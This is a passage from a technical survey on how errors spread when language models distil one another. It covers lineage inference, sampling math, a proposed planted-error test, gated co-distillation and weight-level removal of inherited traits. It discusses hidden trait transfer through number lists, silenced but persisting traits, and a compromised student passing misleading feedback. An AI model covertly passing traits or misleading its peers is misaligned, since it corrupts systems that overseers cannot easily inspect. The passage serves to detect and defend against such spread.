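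For mutual distillation, the developer should also record the prompts, the loss and the number of steps in each round, and save every model's weights before the round begins. The developer can then test the saved checkpoints with the question about the bridge to find when each model started giving the wrong year, 1931.

If nobody kept a record, some of the lineage can still be recovered. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, do this without access to weights. Fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of the training examples, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to their answers. Models later fine-tuned from that model inherit the rise. For a possible parent, a possible child and one task, they compute

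deviation = average over the task's examples of (child's log-likelihood − parent's log-likelihood)

If the guessed parent is correct, the deviation should be large only for the task the parent was trained on to produce the child. The deviation rises on two or more tasks for a grandparent and falls for a descendant mistaken for a parent. Ogawa and colleagues use these patterns to score every ordered pair and choose the tree with the highest total. In tests on 25 small trees of models, they found the right parent 74% of the time using the original training examples. Random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models.

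The method requires a list of all the fine-tuning tasks. It also assumes that no model is missing and that each model has exactly one parent. Models that have taught each other violate the last assumption, because each is partly a parent of the others.

*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares models using only the text they produce, so its method also works through a commercial interface. The method collects each model's answers to 600 prompts, turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and compresses the vectors into one short fingerprint per model. Among 305 models, the fingerprints revealed undocumented relationships. The distance between two fingerprints is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. A close match doesn't show why the models are similar either, but it is a reason to ask the developers or compare the weights.

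### How many samples rule out a rare error

Before any exchange, the developer should measure how often each model already makes the errors of its future teachers. Li and colleagues found that a starting rate of about one in a thousand could be enough for reverse KL to amplify an error. If a model makes an error in a share p of its answers, independently each time, the chance that n answers contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

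n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p

| Error rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Answers needed, all without the error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Tests are often too small to rule out low error rates. Finding no errors in 808 answers, the size of Li and colleagues' samples, rules out only rates above 0.37%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers if none contains the error, and about 4,750 if one does. The developer should set the number of answers in advance, because adding more after each error makes a false pass more likely.

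The samples must also cover enough different questions. Suppose a model makes an error half the time on one question in 500 and never on the others, so its overall error rate is 0.1%. If the developer asks 3,000 different questions once each, the chance of missing the error is 5%. If the developer asks 750 questions four times each, the chance is 24%, although the number of answers is the same.

A model's probabilities, where available, can give an earlier warning. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, students trained with a version of reverse KL that scored every possible token made almost no errors within 42 steps, but the probability of the error was already rising. In runs of 210 steps, all five students acquired the error.

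Greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token, can hide an inherited error. An answer with a probability of 0.2 never appears if another has 0.8. In sampled answers, Li and colleagues' Qwen3 students made their teacher's error as often as the teacher did, but their greedy answers remained almost perfect. With Llama and Olmo 3, greedy answers did get worse.

The way developers score checkpoints can also favour the faulty ones. Li and colleagues studied 13 groups containing both healthy and failing checkpoints. Selecting checkpoints by the quality of only those outputs that a program could read picked a failing one 62% of the time, compared with 30% for random selection. Scoring unusable outputs as zero requires no extra resources and avoided the failing checkpoints in all 13 groups, although the sample is small.

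An error may also depend on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down three chains of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained only on lists of numbers from its predecessor. With the default system prompt, the first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of their answers about animals and the tenth in 21.1%. Without that prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but on every question their internal activations were still shifted towards those of the teachers that preferred owls. When Vo and colleagues added such a shift to the untreated model, it began to mention owls even without the system prompt.

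Each student gave only 60 answers in that test, so a rate of up to about 5% could have gone unnoticed. Still, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* finds that transferred traits can disappear when the system prompt changes. A developer should therefore sample with both the training system prompt and the one planned for deployment.

### A proposed test with a planted error

Measuring starting rates shows which models are at risk but not whether an error will spread. No published experiment appears to have followed a planted error through language models that distil each other. The test proposed here compares five arrangements of four models:

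| Arm | Models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Three clean forks, one erring fork | Each learns alone |
| One-way | Three clean forks, one erring fork | The erring fork stays frozen and teaches the others |
| Mutual, clean | Four clean forks | All teach each other |
| Mutual, erring fork | Three clean forks, one erring fork | All teach each other |
| Mutual, erring outsider | Three clean forks, one erring model from another base | All teach each other |

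The planted error should be harmless and easy to count. Made-up opening years for invented bridges would work, since models won't find them corrected or repeated on the web.

1. The tester invents 200 bridges and trains every model until it gives the right year for each.
2. They choose half of the bridges at random and train one model to give a particular wrong year for those in 40% of its answers.
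3. They sample every model separately, and record how often it gives the right year, the planted year and any other year.
4. The models train for one round, with the same prompts and number of steps in every arm.
5. The tester repeats steps 3 and 4 for several rounds, then switches off the exchange and trains each model on true labels to see whether the error fades.

The untouched bridges are a control within every run. If the planted kind of mistake becomes more common for them too, the models are losing accuracy in general. This control matters most in the outsider arm, which has no clean counterpart among the five.

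Comparing the clean mutual arm with the independent one shows how much the exchange makes ordinary mistakes coincide. Comparing the erring-fork arm with the one-way arm shows whether the clean forks correct the erring one before they learn from it. The outsider arm is harder to interpret, because a model from another base may also differ in skill or vocabulary. Ideally, the outsider would have the same architecture and similar accuracy but different initial weights.

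Planting the error on only half of the bridges lets testers see the models err together. If two models each give the planted year in 20% of their answers about every bridge, they will both give it 4% of the time, as would unrelated models with that error rate. If each gives it in 40% of answers about the same half and none about the other half, the overall rate is still 20%, but they will both give it 8% of the time.

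The tester should compare this joint rate with its value before the exchange, because the models' errors won't be independent even then. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that three frontier models from different providers, each 91% to 93% accurate at judging other models' answers, made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Each arm needs several runs. If the chance of acquiring the error is three in eight, as in Li and colleagues' longer Qwen3 runs, four runs would all stay clean 15% of the time, and seven runs bring that below 5%. Five arms then require 35 runs for each training method. The test has to use the training method planned for production, because transfer can depend on its details. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* finds that transfer first rises and then falls as the adapters get larger, so a clean result at one adapter size doesn't rule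 out transfer at another.

Parts of this design come from related experiments. A tester should follow several rounds because, in Vo and colleagues' chain experiment, most of the loss came in the first step, and after that each student kept on average about 90% of its predecessor's rate. They also ran a chain with no planted preference. Another chain failed to pass on the preference because its teacher wrote so much text instead of numbers that the filter removed nearly all of its output, so a tester should record how much training data each model supplies. Two of the three successful chains started from teachers that Vo and colleagues had chosen because most of their output passed the filter, so the decay rate may not be typical.

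*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) tracks false details over five rounds in which articles written by models become input for later articles. The models' weights never change, so it tests the effect of reading rather than distillation. Its annotators check for the false detail and the correct one separately, which is sensible because a long answer can contain both. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2024) is closer to mutual distillation, but it uses classifiers. Several participants learn by sharing predictions on a public dataset, and some of them can send any probabilities they choose after seeing the honest participants' predictions. A fixed planted error is a milder test than an attacker who can adapt in this way.

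### What the remedies stop and what they cost

| Remedy | What it can stop | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified labels | Individual and common errors | Errors on questions without labels | Checking answers |
| A gate on teachers | Bad advice from a weaker model | Errors that all the models share | A validation set, and some lost teaching |
| Reverse KL | Fast spread of a rare error | Errors the student already makes | Perhaps slower learning of rare good behaviour |
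| Teachers of other lineages | Errors inherited from the base model | Errors from common training data | A risk of unstable training |
| A model kept out of the exchange | Unnoticed changes in the group | Errors it shares with the group | Running and maintaining an extra model |

Verified labels are the only remedy here that directly corrects an error shared by every model. They are expensive, so it matters where a developer uses them. Checking questions on which the models disagree settles errors that only some of them make, but it can't find errors they all share. Some of the labeling budget should therefore go to questions on which all the models agree. If the models answer all 299 questions in a random sample of these correctly, the sampling rule above rules out an error rate of 1% or more.

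Reverse KL adds little overhead if the developer already uses on-policy distillation, but it only delays errors, so the developer has to measure starting rates again before each round.

### Gating unreliable teachers

On-Policy Co-Distillation is the clearest test so far of a gate between language models that teach each other. Byeon and colleagues made three students by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B separately on chemistry, physics and materials science. They then trained the students in pairs, using questions from both students' fields, as follows:

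1. At the start of a round, both students answer validation questions in the two fields. Their scores determine which of them may act as tutors.
2. One student, the tutee, writes eight answers to each training question. If the other student has passed the gate, it comments on each answer without revealing the correct option.
3. A copy of the tutee sees the question, the comment and one of the tutee's own correct answers, if there is one. The tutee trains to match the probabilities that this better-informed copy gives to each token of the answer.
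4. After a set number of steps, the two students swap roles.

A program also discards comments that don't refer to a concept in the question, and about three quarters remain. The tutor influences the tutee only through these comments and never supplies probabilities itself. The known answers determine which of the tutee's attempts count as correct.

The gate uses each student's shortfall from the better score in each field:

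gap = sum over both fields of (best score − own score) / best score

A student may tutor only if its gap is at most 0.2. Before joint training, the student that was stronger in physics scored 51.6% in physics and 37.3% in chemistry, and its partner scored 48.6% and 56.3%. If their validation scores were similar to these test scores, their gaps were 0.34 and 0.06, so only the partner could tutor in the first round. By the same calculation, one student could tutor in the chemistry and materials pair, and both could in the materials and physics pair. Tutoring therefore probably began one-way in two of the three pairs.

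Both students improved in both fields in all three pairs. The table gives their accuracy in percent before and after training.

| Pair | Student stronger in | First field | Second field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, physics | Materials | 65.1 → 70.5 | 48.1 → 55.3 |
| Materials, physics | Physics | 56.0 → 66.1 | 51.6 → 54.3 |
| Chemistry, materials | Chemistry | 56.3 → 71.3 | 56.1 → 69.8 |
| Chemistry, materials | Materials | 37.6 → 57.5 | 65.1 → 66.4 |
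| Physics, chemistry | Physics | 51.6 → 54.1 | 37.3 → 58.9 |
| Physics, chemistry | Chemistry | 48.6 → 58.8 | 56.3 → 70.2 |

Most of the improvement came from training on both fields, not from the tutoring. Byeon and colleagues also trained each student alone on the same questions, once with reinforcement learning and once with self-distillation. Tutored students scored 0.1 to 4.0 points higher than the better of these, and 1.4 points higher on average. Tutoring helped more with preserving what a student already knew. Self-distillation alone lowered a student's score in its own stronger field in three of six cases, while tutoring never did. Tutoring lengthened the average training step only slightly, from 6.25 to 6.66 minutes in the physics and chemistry pair.

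Byeon and colleagues tested the gate by measuring how often a tutor's comment turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Tutors that the gate would have excluded spoiled 6.53% of correct answers, 2.4 times the 2.77% for tutors that passed. On the easiest questions, the rates were 4.75% and 1.13%. Letting the weaker tutors comment only on their own stronger field narrowed the gap but did not close it, as they still spoiled 5.12% of correct answers there, compared with 3.56% for tutors that passed. Some correct answers would probably change if the student tried again without a comment, so the comparison between tutors is more informative than either rate alone.

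Even so, both students in the physics and chemistry pair improved in both fields when tutored without a gate, though by less than with one. A tutor may correct more answers than it spoils, and the break rate doesn't count corrections. *Corroborative Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts both for a text classifier and finds that methods that push models towards consensus often correct more errors but also change correct predictions.

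Their alternative lets two models help each other without matching outputs. Each model learns changes to its answers from labels, and training discourages changes that can't be predicted from the other model's internal features on examples not used to fit the prediction. This did better than training the models separately on all six language tasks they tested. It should suppress quirks that only one model has, but if both models learned the same mistake from the same wrong labels, each could predict the other's change, and the mistake would probably survive.

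In a larger group, the danger is a wrong majority. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) showed models their peers' answers and let them revise their own. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when their peers disagreed among themselves, and 62.9% when their peers all agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement on the correct answer had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%. The questions that models first got wrong were probably harder, which may explain some of the difference. The experiment didn't change any weights, but a student that trains on its revised answers could make such a mistake permanent.

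The gate in On-Policy Co-Distillation wouldn't detect an error that both students share. It compares their scores only with each other, so a question that both get wrong lowers both scores equally. A strong tutor with one wrong date would also pass the gate. Byeon and colleagues' three students could have acquired common errors, because all of them descend from Qwen3-8B and learned from worked solutions by gpt-5-mini, an OpenAI model. Byeon and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the students err on the same questions. They warn that a compromised student could pass misleading feedback to another. Planting an error in one of these students would be a practical start to the five-arm test, since the software and the separately trained students already exist.

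### Outside models and repairs to the weights

Teachers from another lineage can correct an inherited error, but the outside teacher that Ma and colleagues tried almost destroyed their student's ability in mathematics. Using models from different providers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of the three frontier judges had a correlation of 0.56, so averaging their judgments gives about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. If good outside teachers aren't available, a developer can at least train each fork on different data, as Hodel and West did, although the forks still share what they inherited.

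A developer may also be able to remove an inherited trait from a model's weights. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without knowing what the trait is. One teacher model generates several datasets for different tasks, and each dataset is used to train a separate copy of the same base model. The teacher's trait should change all the copies in nearly the same way, while useful skills should change them by different amounts. Suppose three copies move by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 4 and 6 in the direction of a skill. The average change is four times as large for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, which makes the trait stand out. The developer can exaggerate the trait's direction to see how it affects the model's behaviour,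 and then remove it.

The method recovered and suppressed preferences for animals with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. It might also work on a broad habit such as guessing confidently. It is less likely to work on a wrong date, because unrelated tasks may not all change the date in the same way. The calculation returns a direction even when no trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. In mutual distillation, the teachers change from round to round, so the developer would have to freeze one to produce the datasets.

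A model kept out of the exchange neither learns from the group nor teaches it, so its answers can't drift with theirs. The easiest choice is a fork saved before the first round. It doesn't correct anything by itself, but comparing it with the current models shows where a disagreement has turned into agreement, and the developer can check those questions against a reliable source. A saved fork still has the same inherited errors as the other models.

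An outside model can find some inherited errors, though fewer than one would expect from its accuracy. If two models have the same error rate e and an error correlation ρ, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is e + ρ · (1 − e). With an error rate of 8% and the frontier judges' correlation of 0.56, this is about 60%, so the outside model would be right on only about 40% of the questions that a model in the group gets wrong. The developer shouldn't use the outside model's answers as training targets, because the group would learn its errors and the outside model would no longer be an independent check.
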